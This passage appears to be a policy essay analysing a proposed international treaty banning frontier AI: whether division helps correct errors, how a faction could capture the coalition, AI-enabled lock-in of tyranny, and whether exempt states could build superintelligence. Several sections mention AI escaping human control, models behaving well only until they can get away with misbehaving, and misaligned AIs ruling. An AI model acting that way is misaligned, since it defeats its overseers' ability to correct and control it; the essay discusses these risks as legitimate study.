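at distance t from the capital, where β measures how quickly power fades with distance. An empire with its capital in the middle is half a unit from each end, so it needs M = s + β/4 to hold both ends with strength s. Two states whose capitals stand a quarter of a unit from the ends need only s + β/16 each. The cost of an army rises with the square of M, so two small armies can be cheaper than one big one if power fades quickly enough. When the threat comes from one side only, the empire has the advantage, because it can draw on the whole continent to defend a single border.

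Europe faced threats from several directions, while China's worst enemies came from the steppe to the north. Rival states also arm against each other, which is wasteful in peacetime under Ko and colleagues' model. They report that the average European paid taxes worth 58 grams of silver in 1750, compared with about 12 grams in China. But a unified China suffered greater losses when its defences failed. Ko and colleagues cite an estimate that its population shrank by 30 million, or about a third, between 1223 and 1292, around the time of the Mongol conquest. They count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people, and two in Europe.

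These results are about surviving invasions and have little bearing on whether rival states notice bad rules. They also may not apply to an AI regime. Missiles and remote off-switches lose very little strength with distance, so a modern enforcer would have a much smaller β than a Ming emperor.

Political division also did less visible harm. *Political Fragmentation and the Spatial Allocation of Human Capital* (2026) presents evidence that Europe's many borders kept highly educated people from moving, and that where they lived affected which regions prospered. This complicates Mokyr's picture of thinkers escaping abroad, because a border that protected the refugees who crossed it could also keep many others from trying.

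### Two attempts to measure the effect

In a 1975 statistical test, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton divided European history into 127 generations and compared the number of notable creative people in each with political conditions when they were growing up. Political fragmentation seemed to affect how many emerged, according to *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his papers.

A year later Simonton tested the idea again, using 122 generations of twenty years each. He checked whether fragmentation in one generation went with creativity in the next, as one would expect if growing up in a divided continent made people more creative. None of these correlations was statistically significant, and he concluded that the original hypothesis was probably too simple. But he found that fragmentation led to a wider range of philosophical beliefs in the following generation. Division may therefore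 do more to produce disagreement than achievement, which supports the early steps of the comparison argument more than the later ones.

Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, ran a different test using only Chinese history. In the ChinaTalk interview *Autocracy and Stagnation*, he says his team spent six years turning Joseph Needham's 27-volume history of Chinese science into a database. They counted the inventions in each period and divided by the population. The rate peaked between the fall of the Han dynasty in 220 and the Sui reunification in the late sixth century, when China was split among warring kingdoms. Because the test compares China with itself, differences between Chinese and European culture can't explain the result.

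But war can raise inventions per head just by killing people. Ko and colleagues report that official records put China's population above 50 million before the Han collapse, and that a modern estimate for the late third century is 23 million. On those figures, the same number of inventions would be more than twice as many per person. SCCEI's *Lessons of History*, a Stanford centre's summary of a lecture by Huang, also places the height of inventiveness from the fourth century BCE to the sixth century CE, a period that includes more than four hundred years of unity under the Qin and Han. The Song dynasty produced or improved gunpowder, printing and the compass. Huang treats it as a unified empire and an exception, but it shared the region with strong rival states, so one could count it as a case of either unity or division.

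The summary describes the decline only as correlated with political unity and "potentially causally linked" to it. According to the South China Morning Post, Huang's book overstates parts of the record.

The choice of cases is a problem throughout this debate. Turchin lists rival explanations for Europe's rise, including English coal, access to the Americas, late marriage and the Black Death. Scheidel replies that every leading theory depends on the absence of a Roman-style empire. That may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because almost any finding can count in its favour. Turchin proposes looking at more places. Political division coincided with invention in classical Greece, northern Italy and China's Warring States period. Mo, Elvin and colleagues note that India, the Islamic Middle East and Japan were also divided for long periods, which writers on Europe tend to overlook.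 Turchin observes that Southeast Asia and southern India, like Europe, were sheltered from the steppe and rarely formed large empires, yet neither started an industrial revolution.

The evidence makes it plausible that division helps people find and keep better ideas, at least where news travels between the parts. It doesn't show that division is enough, or how large the benefit is.

### Lerner's case against a single response

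In *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018), the American law professor Craig Lerner applies this thinking to threats that could destroy civilisation. He criticises the assumption that a global danger always requires a global institution. Experts may misjudge which danger is greatest or how to deal with it, and a single institution gives them fewer chances to discover their error.

Part of Lerner's worry is groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to adopt what they take to be the consensus. Analysts usually advance by telling their superiors what they want to hear, and those who dissent may have left by the time events prove them right. In 1983 one CIA analyst wrote a memo on the Soviet Union's failing economy, low birth rate and weakening hold on its satellite states, but few colleagues agreed that the country might soon collapse. The technical body of an AI coalition could be especially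 prone to groupthink, since people who doubted that ASI was dangerous would seldom apply to work there.

Lerner's other argument is for redundancy. Suppose that ten independent teams work on a problem, each with a 10 percent chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

Lerner thinks that this is much better than the odds for all the teams' members working as one group. But the calculation needs real independence. The space shuttle *Challenger* had more than one seal in each joint of its booster rockets, and they failed together in 1986 because the cold affected them all in the same way. Teams can share a flaw too. Suppose there is an even chance that all ten start from the same false assumption and must fail, and that otherwise each has a 20 percent chance of success. Each team's overall chance is still 10 percent, but the chance that at least one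 succeeds falls to

0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45 percent.

Ten governments that hired researchers from the same few universities and AI companies might get less variety than their number suggests.

The calculation also assumes that one success is enough, as it is in a search for a vaccine or a way to deflect an asteroid. But if a single failed project could kill everyone, having more projects increases the danger. Ten projects that each had a 10 percent chance of disaster would together have a 65 percent chance of causing at least one. Lerner accepts that danger to other countries is the usual argument for central control, and thinks one must weigh the costs and benefits case by case.

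Lerner wrote that no government could really stop AI experiments, because individuals and small groups could do them cheaply and unnoticed. That is still true of small experiments, but frontier models need large clusters of specialised chips. A ban would therefore be easier to enforce than Lerner expected, and fewer outsiders would be running the experiments that might show the ban was a mistake.

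### Substitutes inside the regime

A regime without outsiders could still have critics inside it. Scientists in member states could publish arguments against a limit, and newspapers could report which medicines companies said they could not develop. The ozone treaty's members corrected their HFC problem themselves. But under Article VIII, critics of an AI regime could not run many of the experiments they needed to prove their point. They could still study what DeepSeek-V3 and other models above the limit had done before the ban.

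The regime could also appoint a "red team", a group whose job is to argue that the official view is wrong. Lerner notes that the United States passed a law in 2004 establishing something similar for its intelligence agencies, but doubts that such a group can stay independent inside the institution it criticises. A red team would probably do better if its members had secure jobs outside the regime, in countries with different views of AI, than if they hoped for promotion within it.

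Supervised experiments would come closer to replacing an outsider. The coalition could train a model slightly above the limit in a guarded facility, test it for months, and double the computation only if the results were good. Seven doublings would raise the computation from 10²⁴ to about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors would see everything, which they could not do in a hostile state, and members would have less reason to suspect faked results. But the coalition would choose which experiments to run. Officials who were sure the limit was right might see no point in testing it, and either Washington or Beijing could refuse to allow an experiment.

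Members could also try different rules. Lerner compares this to the American states, which can serve as laboratories for new laws. In a footnote he cites the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who doubts that experiments need independent states, because a central government can try different approaches in different places. An AI coalition might let half of its willing members grant exemptions for medical models now and the other half five years later, choosing the order by lot. Differences between the two groups would be better evidence than most comparisons with an outsider, whose poverty might be due to the embargo rather than its rules.

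Some members could adopt tighter rules as well. If one country monitored training runs from 10²¹ FLOP upward, lost little by doing so, and caught a dangerous project that others had missed, that would show the common rule was too lax. Such experiments could improve much of what a regime does, including its licences, inspections and exemptions, even if every state belonged to it.

### The experiment nobody could permit

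These substitutes work best on questions that members can answer without building the systems they fear. A trial below the limit can show how useful small models are, and researchers can extrapolate to larger ones. But a ban on frontier AI rests on a claim about what would happen beyond that trend, once a system was capable enough to escape human control. If the ban is too strict, that claim is false, and the direct way to show this would be to build such a system and see what happens.

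Climbing towards that point in supervised steps would help less than it seems. After n training runs without a disaster, the highest risk per run that the record cannot rule out, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the seven doublings, this is about 35 percent. Getting it below 1 percent would take about 300 safe runs. Even that number assumes that every run carries the same risk, but the worry is that the next model may differ from the last. A weak model might behave well because it is trustworthy or because it couldn't get away with behaving badly, and we can't tell which until the model is strong enough to get away with it.

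An outsider could supply the missing evidence by doing what the regime forbids, but if the regime were right about the danger, everyone might die. A good theory of how AI systems work could provide some of that evidence more safely. Engineers can predict how a long bridge will behave before anyone builds it, because they understand steel and have built many shorter bridges. If researchers came to understand AI systems that well, members might lift the ban based on calculations and small tests. But the regime might forbid some of the research needed to reach that understanding, and a government that already feared the result would have to trust a theory about machines that had never existed.

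## Capture of the regime and whether it would last

Evidence would do little to persuade a faction that had captured the regime for its own ends, and capture can look just like a mistake from outside. Suppose the coalition refuses to let Peru train a medical model. The refusal may be a mistake if officials sincerely think the model is dangerous, but it is capture if they refuse because a company close to them sells a competing product. Peru might receive the same letter in either case.

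Capture is attractive because the faction does not have to build anything. The Nazis took over a German government that already had police, courts and an army. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the concern that a totalitarian group could take over a powerful global institution in a similar way.

### Who could take control of the MIRI coalition

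The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the coalition an Executive Council and a technical body. The Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and approves inspections of suspicious sites. It also appoints the Director-General, who runs the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. The Council can act only unanimously, but any one member can veto the technical body's actions.

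A faction might begin with the technical body, because it drafts the definitions. When waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundary of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A director in league with a few licensed companies could therefore outlaw a competitor's research for a month. The text does not clearly prevent the director from issuing a similar order on day thirty-one, but Washington or Beijing could veto that one too.

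Controlling one of the two governments would help the faction much more. It could block any loosening of the rules and any attempt to recall a friendly Director-General. It would also see everything the technical body learned, because Article X forbids the body to withhold information from either government. It still could not pass a new rule if the other government objected.

A faction that controlled both governments, or two governments that wanted the same thing, could rewrite the agreement. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree on it. They must send the proposal to every member state with their reasons, and other members may suggest amendments, but the Council need not adopt them. All members may attend a review conference every three years, but the conference cannot change the text. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say major revisions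 need "substantial support from the parties", but Article XIV requires only the Council's consensus. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment does not bind a member that rejects it, but a treaty can provide otherwise, and this one seems to.

Article XV requires a state to give a year's notice before leaving, and during that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could not readily find conditions this strict in earlier treaties. Bolivia, for example, left the drug treaty and rejoined with an exception for coca, without having to destroy its coca fields first.

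The need for consensus makes the coalition hard to seize but easy to freeze. Suppose each of the two governments has an independent 10 percent chance of falling to a hostile faction within fifty years. The chance that both fall is 0.1², or 1 percent, while the chance that at least one falls is

1 − 0.9² = 19 percent.

With five members on the Council, the chance that all fall drops to 0.001 percent, but the chance that at least one falls rises to about 41 percent. Adding members therefore makes it harder for a faction to impose new rules but easier for one to keep a bad rule in place. The protection against new rules would be weaker in practice, because the same economic crisis or political movement could bring similar people to power in several countries.

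### What a faction would inherit

Most of the coalition's powers have a reasonable purpose, and most would also be useful to a faction.

| Power | Purpose in the draft | What a faction could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A register of large chip clusters, updated at least every 90 days (Article V) | Finding undeclared chips | Locate every rival's computing power |
| Approval of chip transfers and limits on chip production (Articles V and VI) | Preventing smuggling and stockpiling | Supply friends and starve opponents |
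| Access to the code and data for monitored training runs (Article IV) | Checking for forbidden methods | See what opponents are building |
| Remote off-switches (Article VII) | Stopping chips whose use inspectors cannot verify | Shut down a critic's computers |
| Interviews with researchers and checks on their employment (Article IX) | Detecting secret projects | Find and intimidate experts who object |
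| Exemptions from the training limits (Article IV) | Allowing medical technology, safety tests and other safe work | Train models that nobody else may train |

The exemptions could matter most in the long run. The Director-General can exempt any activity they deem safe, unless a Council member vetoes it. A faction in control of both governments could therefore ban advanced AI for everyone else while developing it under its own exemption.

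Capturing the coalition would not be enough to rule the world. The coalition would have no army or police force and would depend on members' intelligence services for much of its information. Each member would punish its own researchers under its own laws. No article gives the coalition authority over elections, newspapers or courts. Members such as France or Russia, if they joined, would still have nuclear weapons.

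How much this matters depends on where the faction holds power. A corrupt Director-General would have files and inspectors but no soldiers. A faction that ruled in both Washington and Beijing would already command the world's two strongest armed forces, so the treaty would mainly give it information about everyone's computers and a legal excuse for Protective Actions.

### Why past tyrannies ended

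The best-known argument that a worldwide tyranny could last comes from "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Caplan had posted the argument's main steps on the economics website Econlib in 2005.

Caplan's argument starts from how briefly the worst regimes lasted. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Both communist parties stayed in power, but their new leaders did not want to rule as the old ones had. Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime can last only if it solves the problem of succession.

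A totalitarian regime could try to raise future leaders who have never encountered foreign ideas. But while freer countries exist, a regime that shuts out the world risks falling dangerously behind them. If it opens up enough to compete, its future leaders learn how other people live and may lose faith in the system. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma.

A world government would remove the dilemma, because it would have no rivals to keep up with and its people would have no foreigners to envy. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the main political danger, and anything that helps to solve the problem of succession as the main technological danger.

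North Korea is a hard case for this argument. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, even though neighbouring South Korea is far richer and freer. Caplan suggests part of the explanation in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, a 2021 commentary on George Orwell. Nobody invades a nuclear power, he writes, so the Kims can ignore world opinion however backward their country becomes. If nuclear weapons make it safe to fall behind, a tyranny can seal itself off without first conquering the world. Free neighbours then do less to undermine it than Caplan's argument assumes, though they still help its victims. More than 30,000 North Koreans have escaped to the South.

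Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more, a figure he repeated in a 2008 post on Econlib. In the chapter, he lowers the estimate to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country remains. He admits that guesswork is involved, but the 250-fold difference shows how much importance he places on having countries outside a world government.

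If one spreads the 5 percent evenly over ten centuries, the chance that such a government emerges in any one of them is

1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.5 percent.

80,000 Hours' own rough estimate for about the next century is below 1 percent, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Neither covers what would happen to a captured AI treaty.

Caplan also warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat." His argument depends largely on those fears being exaggerated. In the same post, he said that of all the dangers in the book, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. Someone who expects ASI to kill everyone could accept everything he says about tyranny and still want the treaty.

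### Kant's prediction of collapse

Immanuel Kant also preferred a world of separate states, even with the risk of war between them. But he did not think a single ruler of the world would last. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose force as the territory under one government grows. He thought a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", destroy the seeds of good, and finally decay into anarchy.

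Large empires have often struggled to control their own officials. Governors, generals and tax collectors could ignore the emperor's orders, sell exemptions or rebel. The Mongol Empire, the largest contiguous empire in history, broke into rival states within about sixty years of its founding.

Kant's argument gives some reason to think a captured regime would end, but no reason to think anyone would correct it. Survivors of the collapse might have neither the old institutions nor the knowledge to run them. If the ban had been the only thing preventing ASI, and MIRI is right about the danger, they might not have time to rebuild.

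Kant and Caplan also assumed that a ruler needs other people to govern distant regions obediently and to take over when the ruler dies. Advanced AI might do both jobs.

### How AI could prevent decay

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman work through this possibility in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). By lock-in they mean, roughly, an event that settles some important feature of the long-term future that was uncertain before. The case that matters here is a captured regime that would then very probably persist for an extremely long time. The three assume that AGI exists and can do any job at least as cheaply as a person. They then make three claims:

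1. People could preserve detailed descriptions of values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, people could build AI-run institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently and faithfully, until something external stopped them or the values themselves called for stopping.
3. Such an institution could keep pursuing its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, provided that the great bulk of the world's economic and military powers backed its creation and gave it the means to defend itself.

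A written constitution is easy to copy exactly, but later judges disagree about what it means. An AI-run institution could also preserve the AI that interprets the text. It could store copies of that original AI in many places, use error correction to keep them identical, and start a fresh copy whenever a hard question came up.

AI systems that learned from experience might still drift away from their original goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting them often, testing them in simulated situations, and having other AIs supervise them. If the drift was random, the institution could also put decisions to a vote. Suppose nine AIs each have an independent 10 percent chance of having drifted enough to decide wrongly. The chance that five or more of them are wrong is

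Σ C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9, ≈ 0.0009,

or less than one in a thousand. Voting would not help if all nine shared a flaw from their training. An institution that could not otherwise rule out drift might forbid whatever caused it, which in an extreme case would mean stopping philosophy or even all technological progress.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s or trained an AI to imitate him closely. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. No heir could have lost faith and no distant governor could have rebelled, which would have removed both the weakness that Caplan thought most important and Kant's reason for expecting collapse.

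The conditions are demanding, however. Somebody would have to solve the alignment problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its builders intend. Finnveden and his co-authors suspect that people could do this with enough time and effort. They think that if people failed and kept building stronger AI anyway, the likely result would be rule by misaligned AIs rather than a return to ordinary politics. Their claims concern what is feasible, not what is likely, and they allow that almost nobody might want to create an unchangeable institution.

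The institution would also need military and economic dominance that nobody could challenge. But it would not have to make everyone share its goals or control everything they did. Finnveden and his co-authors think it might only need to watch other people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, building an institution of similar strength, or settling parts of space outside its control.

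A refuge could survive even under a permanent regime. A state without chips could still set the world an example and offer dissidents the safety, new career and freedom to complain that Gibbon said a fugitive could find abroad. But no state could ever become powerful enough to make the regime change, so the dissidents would have no chance of revenge.

The MIRI coalition would already do much of the surveillance that a permanent tyranny would need. Inspectors who can find every large chip cluster in the world can also find anyone trying to build a rival institution that runs on AI. But the coalition would lack AGI, because the draft is supposed to stop development before then. A faction that captured the coalition and kept to the ban would still need human soldiers and officials, who could grow old, lose faith or rebel. The ban would protect against permanent tyranny for as long as it also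 applied to the people enforcing it.

That protection has two gaps. The faction could exempt itself and build AGI while its inspectors stopped everyone else. It might also not need AGI, since Finnveden and his co-authors think AI well below human level in some areas could be enough. Models from before the agreement would remain in use, and some might already be good enough at surveillance to make a rebellion much harder to organise.

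### Treaties that enforce themselves

MacAskill describes how a dominant country, company or coalition could make a constitution last indefinitely. It would train an AGI to enforce the constitution and require every military and police robot to defer to that AGI in disputes. It would keep copies of the AGI in several places and regularly reload the original to check that newer versions had not changed. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

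Two countries could do the same with a treaty, without a world government. They would need to verify that all military and police AIs on both sides would uphold it, which would take large advances in understanding how AI systems work. MacAskill thinks both countries might want this, at least for a limited time, because it could prevent a war between them. But if the United States and China bound their AIs to the MIRI agreement without a workable procedure for amending it, and the training limits later turned out to be wrong, the AIs would go on enforcing those limits even after both governments had changed their minds.

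Rulers might eventually not need to spy on people. MacAskill expects that most future beings will probably be AIs whose designers choose their preferences, and thinks parents might one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A ruler who controlled those choices could create a population that sincerely supported the regime. More evidence or another country's example might then have no effect, because nobody would want the regime to change.

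MacAskill thinks all of this is likely enough to matter, though he is not confident that any of it will happen. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be.

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) describes how a single project could become dominant without anyone planning a world government. Whoever built the first AGI would have to decide whom it obeyed, and the obvious choice would be the project's own governing board. If the AGI then improved rapidly into ASI, the board might be able to disarm every other military and prevent anyone else from building ASI, and it would then be free to choose whether to share power.

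The MIRI coalition could reach the same point even though it starts with a ban. If it ended the ban by building AGI in one monitored project, the Executive Council would be the natural choice for the project's board.

Because of that danger, the Forethought note favours a project run by several governments, on terms that expire after a fixed number of years. It cites as a precedent the satellite organisation Intelsat, which began under temporary arrangements. Article XV of the MIRI draft instead gives the agreement unlimited duration, although Scher and colleagues intend the restrictions to end once development is safe.

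The note also proposes restricting control to democracies. It cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military. The figure was 31 percent in the countries most likely to join such a project, which is lower but not reassuring. China would have no seat under this plan, whereas the MIRI agreement could not work without China. The note describes its conclusions as weakly held, and its author has set aside the line of research it came from.

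### When the rulers are rivals

A council that included both the United States and China might seem to answer Caplan. Each country has nuclear weapons, a huge economy and a political system unlike the other's, so each would remain outside the other's control. If a faction took over the US government, China could veto its proposals. The Forethought note makes a similar point about any project run by several governments, since the others can resist if one becomes more authoritarian.

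This protects well against capture by one government, but less well if the two governments want the same thing, and both could easily want to keep everyone else behind in AI. They might approve exemptions for each other's armed forces and refuse them to India and Europe, even while disagreeing about Taiwan, trade and almost everything else.

Companies that secretly agree to keep prices high have a similar arrangement, and it often fails because each company can gain by cheating. Suppose a government gets R a year from keeping to such a bargain, T a year from cheating until the other side finds out, and P a year after the bargain collapses. If it values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, and the other side takes m years to discover the cheating, it does better to keep to the bargain when

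δᵐ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

With invented values of T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. The bargain survives if the other government would discover cheating within six years, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, but fails if that would take seven.

Under the MIRI draft, each government might discover a breach by the other within weeks, because it would have inspectors at the other's data centres, access to the technical body's records, and its own spies. This monitoring could let each trust the other not to build ASI, but it would also help the two governments keep a corrupt bargain.

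Rivalry can make rulers more secure. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three superstates fight a war none of them can win, and so "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn." Caplan finds much of this implausible, especially the idea that fanatical governments would stop a nuclear war just before it destroyed them, but he agrees that totalitarian regimes keep power by making their subjects afraid of foreign enemies. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports his view that people would lose their basis for comparison if every government were totalitarian, even without a single world state. Several governments therefore offer little protection if they all rule in much the same way.

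The United States and China are far from that at present. An American election could also bring in a president who exposed the bargain, so a faction that wanted to preserve it for generations would have to keep winning elections or abolish them. A deal to hold back other countries' AI seems quite plausible, but a permanent joint tyranny would require much more.

### MIRI's reply

Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers, but they argue that letting the race continue would be worse. A private company would probably build ASI first, perhaps with a government's help. If the ASI obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, and little would stop them from making their rule permanent. A ban would give governments time to design something better. They suggest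 keeping the coalition's powers narrow, sharing control among states and making the coalition's work transparent.

The Forethought note partly supports them. It predicts that a private AGI would obey the company's chief executive, board or largest shareholders, and that dictatorship would be a serious risk. But it predicts that the government of the company's home country would take over the project before that happened, so the people in control might be politicians rather than executives.

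This reply covers only futures in which someone can control ASI. MIRI itself thinks that a race would probably produce an ASI that nobody controls. In that case, the main danger would be extinction, and it would hardly matter who owned the company. The danger of extinction may well make the ban worth its risks, but the comparison between two kinds of tyranny does not show that it is.

Capture could also lead to the same concentration of power that MIRI fears from a race. A faction could take over the coalition, use the inspectors to shut down its competitors, and then build ASI under an exemption. It would have more time than any company in a race, and no close rival. A close race might at least leave several rival powers in place.

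The temptation to capture the regime would be greatest when the ban was ending and ASI had begun to look controllable. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might require a solution to the concentration of power before they lifted the restrictions. But under the Council's original makeup, Washington and Beijing would decide whether anyone had found one, and they would also stand to gain the most power.

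## The case that an exempt state is the greater irreversible danger

People living under a captured regime might eventually find a way to end it, but nobody can correct anything after human extinction. If a state outside the regime could cause extinction by building ASI, exempting that state to preserve the chance of future correction might destroy that chance.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

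Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey partly by luck, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough. A tiny fraction of people will always want to destroy a city, and in that world hundreds of them could have done it.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

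1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Humanity could recover from losses on that scale, so the argument about irreversible danger depends on a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the disaster is extinction or something equally permanent.

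Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might give powerful states an incentive to do something disastrous. A state could also cause a disaster by miscalculation. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. A state outside the regime that was working on ASI might race ahead knowing the risk, or it might miscalculate.

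Bostrom's argument allows no exemptions where a single failure could be catastrophic. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, he writes, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to prevent it. By this reasoning, a well-run state that refused to watch its citizens because it valued their privacy would resemble a failed state that harbours pirates, even though Gibbon's fugitive would have thought of it as a refuge.

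Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also admits that global governance could create a "single point of failure", since a captured world government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. He doesn't say which danger is worse. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and stresses the downsides of relying too much on governance. His doubt concerns technology in general, so the case for an AI ban could survive it if ASI in particular were a black ball.

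### Why one developer would be enough

Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and argue that even this would be unacceptable. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Exempting one capable country would therefore limit how long the ban could work, although they say it is unclear how far today's best models are from artificial superintelligence.

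In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, one of the draft's four authors, lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He rates weak deterrence and a state's refusal to accept inspectors as reversible, but more efficient training methods and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse.

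Models are easy to copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the largest downloadable models occupy about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable hard drive. No one yet knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. If the coalition bombed Peru's data centre a week after training finished, it might destroy the building but leave copies of the model elsewhere. Barnett thinks governments may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it, and therefore recommends acting early.

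This is a good reason to fear an exempt state more than a strict rule, since governments can loosen a ban but cannot recall a model. But Barnett's list covers only the ways of losing the power to restrain AI and omits the loss of the power to lift those restraints, which would happen if a faction captured the coalition and made its rule permanent.

### Could an outsider do it without the coalition's chips?

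An exempt state is dangerous only if it can build ASI, and few states could currently come close. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Our latest work* that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's centre uses Chinese chips. If China joined the coalition, the remaining outsiders would lack even those, and Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

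Exempt states would still have the chips they had already bought or smuggled. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so much of it is elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60 percent of all AI computing power ever sold is less than a year old (1 − 1/2.5), and the coalition would have far more of it to find with each year of delay. Barnett thinks pressure or the threat of force might handle a few uncooperative states, but enough untracked chips in those states could make the system unworkable.

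A disclosure by Anthropic suggests how many chips would matter. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. A reply pointed out that the strongest models may have used more. At the speed assumed earlier for H100s, an outsider with 10,000 of them could do 10²⁶ operations in

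10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 10⁴) = 10⁷ seconds, or about four months.

The chips would have cost about $300 million in 2025, which many governments could afford. Sixteen H100s, the most the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities, would need about 200 years.

More efficient training would shorten both times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models of similar ability and measures how much less computation the later ones needed. It estimates a gain of about sixfold a year, between the threefold and sixtyfold estimates given earlier. For sixteen chips to train a model as good as today's 10²⁶ FLOP models within a year, the computation needed would have to fall about 200-fold. That would take nearly five years at threefold a year, three years at sixfold and about fifteen months at sixtyfold.

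Those periods assume that research continues at its present pace, but the MIRI draft would forbid much of it in member states. An outsider could continue with its own researchers, and an embargo might not slow them much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models (2025)* finds that only very tight limits on computing power would dramatically slow progress in training methods. But an outsider would probably have few qualified researchers, since Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world have the skills. It could save some effort by starting from published models. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable model was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills.

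An outsider could be dangerous even if it stayed behind. The "meek" models discussed earlier can eventually approach any ceiling on performance, but *Two AI Metrics Diverged* adds that a richer rival can keep its lead forever on tasks that have no ceiling. Winning a war may depend on having the better AI, but an AI may only need a certain level of capability to escape human control. An outsider's AI could reach that level while far behind the best AI the coalition could build.

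Suppose an outsider has a thousandth of the effective computing power it needs for ASI, and better methods multiply that power by g each year. The wait is

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(g),

or about 6 years if g is 3, and 17 years if g is 1.5. If g is 1, meaning no progress at all, the outsider never gets there. The embargo delays the outsider, but only an end to progress in training methods would stop it. Nobody knows how large the gap really is. A small country without the coalition's chips seems unlikely to build ASI within a few years, but that is much harder to rule out over the decades that the ban might have to last.

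### Would fear be enough?

The coalition might not need to coerce outsiders who feared ASI themselves. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument about the great powers in *The Manhattan Trap*. The usual case for an American race to ASI assumes that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those assumptions, a race could provoke a war or produce an ASI that nobody controlled, and that even a controlled ASI could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

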